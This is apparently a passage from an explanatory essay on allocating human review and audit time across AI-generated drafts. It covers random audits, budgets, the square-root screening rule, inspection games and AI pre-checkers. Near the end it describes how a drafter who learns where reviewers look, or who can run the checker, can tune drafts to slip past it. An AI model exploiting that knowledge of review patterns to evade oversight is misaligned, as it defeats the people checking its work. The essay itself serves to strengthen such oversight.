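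In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the method came within 3.4% of the best possible division of labels, while an even division was 36.4% worse than the best. The method needed up to 22.7% fewer labels than an even division for the same accuracy, but with real data from a survey of more than 2,000 people, it needed at most 4.5% fewer. It estimates averages, so a firm that uses it still needs another way to catch individual errors.

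*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses a first round of audits to choose which records to audit next. In a pilot audit of 350 LinkedIn records labelled by an AI model, auditors found 62 cases the model had missed and 8 it had flagged wrongly. The misses accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias (margin of error 58% to 99%), so the next round covered unflagged records. When the labelling also used a rule based on location, misses accounted for about half of the bias, so the next round covered both flagged and unflagged records.

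In *PAIRAUDIT*, Tao and Jiang (2026) study software that detects attacks on computer networks. Human reviewers can check 10% of cases and usually choose those the software is least sure about. Reviewers who do this would never see an attack that the software confidently calls harmless. Tao and Jiang look for such attacks by comparing each verdict with the verdicts on connected computers, since a case can look ordinary by itself but odd beside its neighbours.

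Before adopting the new list, which may replace up to a third of the queue, reviewers check randomly drawn pairs, each made up of one case from the new list and one it would push out. They adopt the rest of the list only if the pairs make it very likely to contain more errors than the cases it would replace. On the four main tasks, this step used between 5% and 7% of the review budget. With that share included in the budget, reviewers corrected 1,887 errors instead of 1,098 on one task and 328 instead of 225 on another.

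On a control task where the new list was worse, reviewers rejected it after 66 checks and corrected 1,097 errors. That was 234 more than if they had adopted it untested (863) and 23 fewer than if they had never tried it (1,120). The results on the four main tasks somewhat overstate how well the method works, because Tao and Jiang selected those tasks retrospectively. They also assumed that reviewers make no mistakes. The pairs compare only two lists, and about 87% of the cases are on neither. The team would still need a random audit to learn how many errors those cases contain.

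*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) instead gives a rule for choosing which AI decisions in a stream to audit, based on the AI's stated confidence or a similar score. The rule keeps the expected share of errors that go unaudited below a chosen limit, however bad the scores are, as long as the auditor catches every error in the decisions she audits.

That is a strong guarantee, but limiting the share of errors that get through can require more checking than is worthwhile. If the scores are useless, letting at most 10% of errors through means auditing about nine decisions in ten, even when only one decision in a thousand is wrong. The best plan for the 10,000 drafts lets 29% of the errors through because finding more would take longer than it saves.

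### Random and targeted reviews side by side

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, already combines random and targeted checks. Each month, every state draws a random sample of households. Auditors re-examine their files, interview them again and collect new information, and the federal government uses the results to estimate what share of benefits each state pays wrongly. Many states also use statistical models to choose cases to review.

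In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, Chohlas-Wood (2026) used the random audits to simulate a review in which an AI system also reads the case files and flags discrepancies. The system can detect wages that a caseworker mistyped from a payslip, but not a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file refers to it. Cases with such omissions look typical, so a reviewer who checked only flagged cases would miss them.

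From October 2027, states that pay 6% or more of benefits wrongly will have to bear part of the programme's cost. In the simulation, 27 jurisdictions started at or above that level. Checking only the AI's flags brought 19 of them below it. Ordinary review of the cases that a statistical model rated as risky brought 25 below it, at a much higher cost. The best result, 26, came from checking the flags first and then giving unflagged cases an ordinary review, starting with the riskiest. In Massachusetts, the AI could not detect enough errors for reviewers who relied on its flags to reach the target.

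Chohlas-Wood assumed the detection rates, such as 80% for errors the AI can see, rather than measuring them on a real system. The result for AI flags alone depended heavily on which errors the AI can see, and ranged from 14 to all 27 jurisdictions under other assumptions. The combined result varied less because people still looked at cases without flags.

The simulation also depended on data from the random audits, which recorded unreported income because the auditors went back to the households and asked. If states had kept only the results of their targeted reviews, nobody could have worked out how many errors the AI's flags would miss.

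### Is it a waste to audit correct drafts?

A manager might object that auditors spend most of a random audit on correct drafts. If 2% of typical drafts contain an error, about 345 of the 352 audited drafts are correct, and an auditor would have found far more errors by spending the 88 hours on odd drafts.

However, the audit also saves time by fixing the errors it finds. At a 2% error rate, it catches about 6.7 errors, and fixing each one saves 590 minutes. That adds up to 66 hours, three-quarters of the time the audit takes, so the audit adds only 22 hours of work overall. Leaving 9,500 typical drafts unread in the false belief that they are safe loses 397 hours on every batch compared with the best plan.

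If the drafts are safe, the audit recovers much less, but it can end a lot of unnecessary checking. Suppose the true rate is 0.2%, but the reviewer believes it is 2% and spends 4.3 minutes on each typical draft. She then uses 680 hours a batch to prevent about 108 hours of harm. If she stops checking because of the audit, the net saving is about 572 hours a batch.

The number of audits also doesn't need to grow with the number of drafts. The 352 clean audits support the same conclusion about 10,000 drafts or 10 million, so a system that many people use needs very little auditing per draft.

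*When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) recommends random full reviews of a fraction of cases because AI errors, unlike people's individual slips, tend to repeat from case to case. If 100 of the 190 errors in typical drafts have the same cause, such as reading the wrong column of a table, a random audit of 352 drafts has about a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Once a reviewer knows the cause, she can search all the drafts for it.

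The objection is right for small jobs. A team with only 500 typical drafts could spend 4.3 minutes on each and finish in 36 hours, less than half the time the 352 audits would take. It should read the drafts unless it can get an estimate from others who use the same system for the same kind of work.

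## How to divide a fixed review budget

The best plan for the 10,000 drafts takes 812 hours of checking, and few managers would grant that much. More often a manager sets a review budget, a fixed amount of reviewer time for a batch. If the reviewer gets 200 hours, she will have to leave many errors that would have been worth finding, so she has to decide where each minute does the most good, not just whether it is worthwhile.

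### Where the next minute goes

As before, another minute on a draft saves an average of remaining risk × (c − R) ÷ κ minutes. With fixed hours, she should give each minute to the draft where this saving is largest. The saving shrinks as she checks a draft, so she starts with the group where it is largest and stays there until it falls to the level of the next group. She then divides her time between the two groups to keep their savings equal.

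When a journal editor with too few reviewers divides the work well, another minute of reviewing is worth the same for every submission that gets any. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) reaches this condition in a model of such an editor. Koopman worked out the same rule for dividing a limited amount of search effort.

In the running example, errors in both groups do the same harm and take equally long to find, so she only has to compare remaining risks. After 11.5 minutes of review, an odd draft's remaining risk falls to that of an unreviewed typical draft, so she spends the first 96 hours on the 500 odd drafts alone. She then spreads the other 104 hours evenly over all 10,000 drafts, at about 37 seconds each. The table compares this plan with three simpler ones.

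| Plan for 200 hours | Minutes per odd draft | Minutes per typical draft | Odd errors caught, out of 100 | Typical errors caught, out of 190 | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same time for every draft | 1.2 | 1.2 | 21 | 41 | 62 |
| Everything to odd drafts | 24 | 0 | 99 | 0 | 99 |
| Hours follow each group's share of errors | 8.3 | 0.8 | 81 | 29 | 110 |
| Next minute where it prevents most harm | 12.1 | 0.6 | 91 | 22 | 113 |

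Dividing the hours evenly among the drafts is by far the worst option. Reviewing only the odd-looking drafts works well for the first 96 hours, but the last 104 hours yield only 9 more errors. Spreading those 104 hours over all the drafts yields 23.

The plan in the third row divides review hours in proportion to errors. Two-thirds of the errors are in typical-looking drafts, so those drafts get two-thirds of the hours. This plan is much easier to explain than the best one and catches about 4 fewer errors, so a team with only a rough idea of its error rates doesn't lose much by using it.

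After 200 hours, the remaining risk is about 1.8% in every draft, roughly twice the 0.85% at which checking stops being worthwhile. Another minute of checking would still prevent about 2.1 minutes of harm. Bartolucci and Vivo use this factor to represent a busy queue, but here it comes from the fixed budget. The manager therefore has a reason to find more hours, up to the full 812.

If an error does 1,200 minutes of harm in a typical draft but still 600 in an odd one, the head start for each odd draft falls from 11.5 minutes to 8.0.

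### Nobody reads a draft in 37 seconds

The best plan gives each typical draft 37 seconds, which is somewhat impractical because a reviewer needs some time just to open a draft and see what it is about.

Suppose that this takes a minute per draft, during which she finds nothing. Her best plan is then to spend 15.4 minutes on each odd draft and 3.9 minutes on each of about 1,100 typical drafts, leaving the other 8,400 unread. This catches about 104 errors, only 5 more than spending all her time on the odd drafts. Dividing her time evenly among all the drafts catches about 11. She has no reason to prefer one typical draft to another, so she may as well pick the 1,100 at random.

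Checking against a fixed list leads to a similar plan. If ten minutes with the list is sure to find any error in a draft, she can check 1,200 drafts in 200 hours. She should check all 500 odd drafts and then 700 typical ones, which catches 114 errors on average.

So the minute-by-minute rule is best read as a rule about order. She should check the odd drafts first, until their remaining risk of error is down to that of the typical ones, and then check a sample of the typical ones thoroughly instead of glancing at each.

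### If the look is a poor guide

All of this assumes that the two error rates are right. The next table varies how the 290 errors in the 10,000 drafts are split between the two groups. For each split, it compares the best plan with the plan above (12.1 minutes per odd draft and 0.6 per typical one) and with even division. The calculations from here on ignore the opening minute again.

| True error rates | Best plan for these rates | Plan that trusts the look | Same time for every draft |
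|---|---|---|---|
| Typical 2%, odd 20% (look is informative) | 113 | 113 | 62 |
| Typical 2.9%, odd 2.9% (look is uninformative) | 62 | 46 | 62 |
| Typical 3%, odd 1% (look is misleading) | 64 | 38 | 62 |

If typical-looking drafts are less likely to contain errors, the reviewer should check the unusual ones first. If looking typical is unrelated to risk, she should ignore it and sort the drafts by something else, such as the stakes, or divide her time evenly. If typical-looking drafts are riskier, she should start with them, but she will catch only about 2 more errors than with an even division, because there are so many of these drafts that an even division already gives them 95% of the time.

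An even division catches 62 errors wherever they are, so it is the safe choice for a reviewer who doesn't know where to look. If the first two rows are the only possibilities, checking typical-looking outputs less catches 52 more errors than an even division when the first row is true and 16 fewer when the second is. It therefore catches more errors on average if she thinks the first row is at least 24% likely.

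A more damaging mistake is to badly underestimate how often typical drafts are wrong, even while correctly believing that odd ones are worse. Suppose typical drafts are wrong 6% of the time, so the batch contains 670 errors, but the reviewer believes the rate is 0.2%. She spends 192 hours on the odd drafts before she thinks a typical one is worth opening, then gives each draft 3 seconds. She catches 105 errors. If she had known the true rate, she would have spent 6.9 minutes on each odd draft and 54 seconds on each typical one, and caught 169 errors.

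The difference of 64 errors comes to about 630 hours of harm, three times the review budget. Dividing the budget evenly would have caught 143 errors, so in this case she would have done better to ignore how typical the outputs looked.

She doesn't need an exact rate to avoid this. If she believed the rate was 2% when it was 6%, she would catch 158 errors and lose only 11. Overestimating the rate is also a milder mistake. A reviewer who believes it is 6% when it is 0.2% catches 78 errors instead of 99.

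### Setting hours aside for random audits

Randomly auditing typical drafts can correct such a belief, but it uses some of the same 200 hours. Suppose the reviewer who believes the rate is 0.2% first spends 50 hours auditing 200 random typical drafts, at 15 minutes each, and then divides the remaining 150 hours using what she has learned. The table assumes that the audits give her roughly the right rate.

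| True error rate of typical drafts | Errors in the batch | Caught without audits | Caught with 50 hours of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 119 | 99 | 98 |
| 6% | 670 | 105 | 149 |

If her belief was right, the audits make her miss one or two errors that she would have caught by using those hours for a twentieth minute of searching odd drafts. If it was wrong, she catches about 44 more errors. The audits are therefore worth doing if she thinks there is more than about a 3% chance that the rate is really 6%.

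Audits reduce the number of errors caught by more when the reviewer's beliefs already lead her to spend substantial time on typical drafts. If her estimate of 2% is correct, spending the same 50 hours on audits lowers her catch from 113 errors to 106, only to confirm that estimate. However, she would also lose less if her estimate were somewhat wrong.

Fewer audits would be enough to detect a mistake this large. Fifty audits take 12.5 hours and lose almost nothing if her belief is right. They have a 95% chance of finding at least one error if the true error rate is 6%, compared with 9% if it is 0.2%. Even if she found only one error and concluded that the rate was 2%, she would go on to catch about 150 errors. She needs the longer audits described earlier only to justify leaving typical drafts unread.

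A simple random draw of outputs to audit will probably be enough, because there may be little to gain from choosing them cleverly. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) studies a team that chooses between AI reviewers by buying the correct answers to some of the questions. On 2,000 multiple-choice questions, the paper's method for targeting which answers to buy needed 6.9% fewer answers than the best fixed order. On 896 numerical reports it needed 1.2% fewer, and a simpler method did better.

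### The square-root rule

Another well-known answer comes from airport security. Press (2009), in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, asked how often staff should pick people for extra screening when some are more likely than others to be planning an attack. Assuming the probabilities were accurate, he concluded that staff should pick each person in proportion to the square root of their probability. In an example from Scientific American's *Face Value*, someone nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist is screened three times as often.

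Suppose exactly one person is the target. Person *j* is the target with probability p, and each screening picks person *j* with probability s. If *j* is the target, staff need 1 ÷ s screenings on average to reach her, so the expected number of screenings is the sum of p ÷ s over everybody. If staff pick uniformly at random among N people, s is 1 ÷ N and the sum is N. If they pick in proportion to p, s equals p, so every term is one and the sum is again N. Screening people in proportion to their risk is therefore no better than ignoring the risk, because staff keep picking the same few innocent people. The sum is smallest when s is proportional to the square root of p.

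The argument depends on the staff not remembering whom they have checked. Press compares them with someone who can list the whole population and check each person once, starting with the most likely. Suppose that one of the 10,000 drafts is wrong and that an odd draft is ten times as likely to be wrong as a typical one. A reviewer who keeps no record of which drafts she has read needs 10,000 draws on average to find the wrong one if she picks drafts with equal probability or in proportion to risk, and about 8,500 with the square-root rule. If she reads each draft only once, starting with the odd ones, she needs about 3,500.

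Reviewers can usually keep a list of what they have read. Review work probably comes closest to airport screening when several people pick drafts from a shared folder without recording which ones have been read, and they can fix that by starting to record it. If the reviewer still divided her 200 hours by the square-root rule, she would spend about 3.2 times as long on each odd draft as on each typical one, and she would catch 87 errors instead of 113.

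Press's rule also treats hard cases in the opposite way to the fixed-budget rule. Press shows that if staff recognise the target only some of the time, they should divide p by the chance of recognition before taking the square root, so harder cases get more looks. Under the fixed-budget rule, a draft with a longer search time usually gets less attention when hours are this short. The rules differ because Press's staff must search until they find the target, even in the hard places, while a reviewer with 200 hours wants to find as many errors as she can and can skip the hard ones.

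Neyman's rule for dividing labels, discussed earlier, also uses a square root. Ye and colleagues use the rule to estimate averages, and in the running example it gives an odd draft 2.9 times the attention of a typical one. Square roots shrink differences, which may be why Ye and colleagues gained so little on their survey data, even though the remaining variation differed tenfold between questions. In scenarios they constructed so that importance, cost and difficulty all varied together, the estimation error was up to 40% lower. If the goal is instead to catch as many errors as possible in 200 hours, an odd draft gets 19 times the attention of a typical one.

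### Ranking by what a review can fix

The fixed-budget rule counts harm and search time as well as risk, and a team could easily drop them and rank drafts by risk alone. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested what this loses. They rank each answer by

estimated chance that it is wrong × how readily it can be fixed × harm ÷ cost of reviewing it,

which has the same form as the value of a first minute of checking.

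The study tested review queues on 720 answers built from public sets of finance questions and scientific claims, half of them made wrong on purpose. Each queue could send 144 answers, or 20%, to review. One measure was the share of wrong answers that nobody reviewed, which can't be lower than 60% here because 144 reviews can catch at most 144 of the 360 errors. The other was the share still wrong after repair, where an answer counted as repaired only if the queue had selected it and the evidence determined a single correction.

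| Ranking | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers not repaired | Harm-weighted share not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By risk alone | 60.5% | 88.1% | 54.9% |
| By review value | 60.0% | 71.6% | 66.8% |

Nearly all the answers in both queues were wrong. Ranking by review value still led to about 102 repairs instead of 43, because it selected nearly all the answers with altered numbers, which a reviewer can correct from the source table. It selected none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim.

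The last column shows that the queue that repaired more errors also left more of the harm unreviewed, because Park and colleagues gave altered numbers the lowest weight for harm and wrong conclusions the highest. They describe this as an intended trade-off. Whether it is a good one depends on what a reviewer can do with an error she can't repair. If she can withhold the answer or send it back, she still prevents the harm, though the second measure doesn't count this, and ranking by risk would have been the better choice here. Ranking by review value makes more sense when she has to deliver a corrected answer before a deadline.

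The advantage in repairs held at every budget tested from 5% to 40%, and also when only 5% of the answers were wrong. It depended on the scores for how readily each kind of error can be fixed, which Park and colleagues set by hand. When they raised the two components of that score by 0.2 each, the advantage disappeared. No human reviewers took part, and every review used the same amount of the budget, so the experiment did not measure search time.

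### If the drafts adapt to the checking

So far we have assumed that where the reviewer looks doesn't affect where the errors are. That isn't true if whoever produces the drafts learns how she checks.

Suppose a contractor produces drafts with an AI system and is supposed to compare each one with its sources before sending it in. Suppose also that skipping this check saves him 20 minutes but always leaves an error in a draft that looks typical. If the reviewer catches the error, the contractor spends 200 minutes on unpaid corrections. He can therefore expect to save time by skipping the check whenever he thinks the chance of being caught is below 20 ÷ 200, or 10%.

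A reviewer who spends all her hours on odd drafts has no chance of catching an error in a typical one. The comparison could then be skipped every time, and errors in the typical group could rise from 190 to 9,500. Her belief that typical drafts were safe may have been correct when she stopped reading them.

Under the best plan, she spends 37 seconds per draft, which gives her a 12% chance of catching each typical error, just enough to deter him. If he lost only 150 minutes for each caught error, she would need a 13.3% chance, which takes 43 seconds per draft. Moving the hours this way reduces the number of errors she catches by less than one out of 113, because small changes in the split have little effect near the best plan.

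If each draft takes a minute to open, raising the chance of catching errors in typical drafts reduces the reviewer's total catch by more. Reading 1,100 typical drafts for 3.9 minutes each gives her only a 5% chance of catching any given error in a typical draft. To reach 10%, she has to read about 2,200, and the total number of errors she catches falls from 104 to 90. She also has to choose the drafts unpredictably. If she always read the longest ones, the person preparing the drafts would check only those against their sources.

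Mathematicians call this kind of problem an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) reviews models in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who wants to hide violations and may falsify data to do so. If the reviewer and the contractor decide at the same time, no fixed choice works for either of them. If she never checks, he always skips, and if he never skips, she has no reason to check. In the stable outcome, both act partly at random. She checks just often enough to make him indifferent between skipping and not skipping, so he skips some of the time.

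The reviewer does better by announcing her checking rate in advance and keeping to it, which the literature calls inspector leadership. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) models an inspector with a limited number of inspections who commits to the same randomised schedule she would have used anyway. In the model, the other side then obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. So the reviewer can safely tell the contractor that she reads about one typical draft in four, but she shouldn't let him find out which ones, or that this month's hours have run out.

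Deterrence also needs a penalty. If the contractor only has to do the skipped comparison when he is caught, he loses the 20 minutes he saved and nothing more, so no checking rate below 100% will deter him.

An AI model doesn't change between updates, so its errors won't shift toward typical-looking drafts because a reviewer checks them less. But if developers train the next version on the reviewer's corrections, and none of those come from typical drafts, the model's typical drafts can get worse relative to the others with each update. Thoroughly checking a few typical drafts, chosen at random, would add their errors to the corrections.

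### More hours, or errors that are easier to find

A manager with extra money could buy more reviewer time or make checking quicker, for instance with the source links suggested earlier. The table shows how many of the 290 errors the best plan catches for each combination of reviewer time and checking speed. Errors in odd drafts still take 5 minutes to find.

| Mean search time for typical-looking errors | 200 hours | 400 hours |
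|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 101 | 116 |
| 5 minutes | 113 | 151 |
| 1.8 minutes | 151 | 215 |

If typical errors take 15 minutes to find, another 200 hours of review catch only 15 more. That prevents about 147 hours of harm, which is less than the time spent reviewing. Cutting the search time to 5 minutes catches almost as many additional errors without any extra hours. Another 200 hours would then prevent about 370 hours of harm, which is well worth the time.

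Cutting the search time again, from 5 minutes to 1.8, is worth as much as doubling the hours. If source links or other aids can cut it that far, it makes sense to do that before hiring.

The size of a draft also affects checking time. In *The Verification Bottleneck*, the editor chooses how much each submission covers and how deeply to review it, picking the combination that achieves a given verified value with the least reviewer time. As drafting takes less effort, the best choice comes to depend only on the checking technology and the reviewers' capacity. A team that uses AI could ask for whichever length of brief is quickest to check, since drafting takes almost no effort.

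### A first pass by AI

Reviewers can also find errors more easily if an AI system looks for them first. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for mathematical proofs, where AI models produce many attempts and experts can read only a few. Because valid proofs are rare, the system may reject only a small share of them, such as 5%, and the paper examines how many invalid proofs it can remove within that limit.

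Nie and colleagues split the checking of a proof into two steps, instead of using the obvious method of asking a model 16 times whether the proof is valid and counting the votes. In the first step, a model breaks the proof into parts and proposes specific errors in each. In the second, a model judges whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. They reason that checking a named error is easier than finding one. On a set of research-level problems, one model scored 0.68 at judging whether whole proofs were valid and 0.90 at judging specific proposed errors (0.5 is chance).

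With the limit at 5%, voting removed 35.9% of the invalid proofs in that set and the two-step method removed 58.0%. Across all their tests, the two-step method left experts 46% fewer invalid proofs to read than voting did, and 57% fewer after extra training of the judging step. The gain for an expert depends on how rare valid proofs are. If p is the fraction of valid ones, the number she reads for each valid proof she keeps is

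1 + (1 − p) × (share of invalid proofs passed) ÷ (p × share of valid proofs passed).

With one valid proof in 100, that comes to about 68 after voting and 45 after the two-step method. These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose the cut-off using the same proofs they tested it on.

Review of AI drafts is the reverse case, since errors are rare, but we can apply the same rates to it. Suppose an AI checker flags 58% of the wrong typical drafts and 5% of the right ones. It flags about 576 drafts, of which 110 are wrong. That is an error rate of 19%, almost the same as for odd drafts. The other 8,900 or so typical drafts are wrong 0.9% of the time.

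| First pass over the typical drafts | Errors caught in 200 hours |
|---|---|
| None | 113 |
| Flags 20% of wrong drafts and 5% of right ones | 128 |
| Flags 36% and 5% (the voting figure) | 152 |
| Flags 58% and 5% (the two-step figure) | 188 |
| Flags 58% and 5%, and flagged errors take 1 minute to find | 207 |

On these numbers, even simple voting helps as much as doubling the reviewer's hours. A model that flags only one error in five still helps. The rates come from proofs, though, and a business brief may be easier or harder for a model to check. A checker that shares the drafting model's habits will probably miss the errors that matter most here, because Tan and colleagues found that detectors do worst on mistakes a model makes consistently.

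There is some evidence that such systems can find errors in polished work. Nie and colleagues ran theirs on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI, and it found a mistake in each. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had missed, and the preprints' main conclusions held after correction. The test used stronger models than the benchmark did, and Nie and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the experts had to dismiss.

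How strict the first pass should be depends on whether wrong acceptances or wrong rejections do more harm. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how a team trained Nemotron, a family of AI models, for olympiad mathematics. The team used 16 AI judgments per proof, eight from each of two versions of the model, and accepted a proof only if all 16 were favorable. When the team relaxed this to 14, the rate of wrongly accepted proofs rose from about 1% to 17%, and they accepted one incorrect proof for each correct proof they recovered. Unanimity suited the team because a wrong acceptance ends the search for a better proof, while a wrong rejection only delays it. Much of the panel's precision came from the two versions catching each other's errors.

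When a reviewer clears typical drafts without reading them, any error she lets through is final, while a needless flag takes a few minutes. She should therefore lean towards more flags than the 5% used here if her hours allow it. With the two-step figures, she would spend all 200 hours on odd and flagged drafts and open none of the 8,900 that the checker passed, which would still contain about 80 errors. If the contractor could run the same checker himself, he could revise his drafts until it passed them, so some of the random audits have to come from the drafts it passed.
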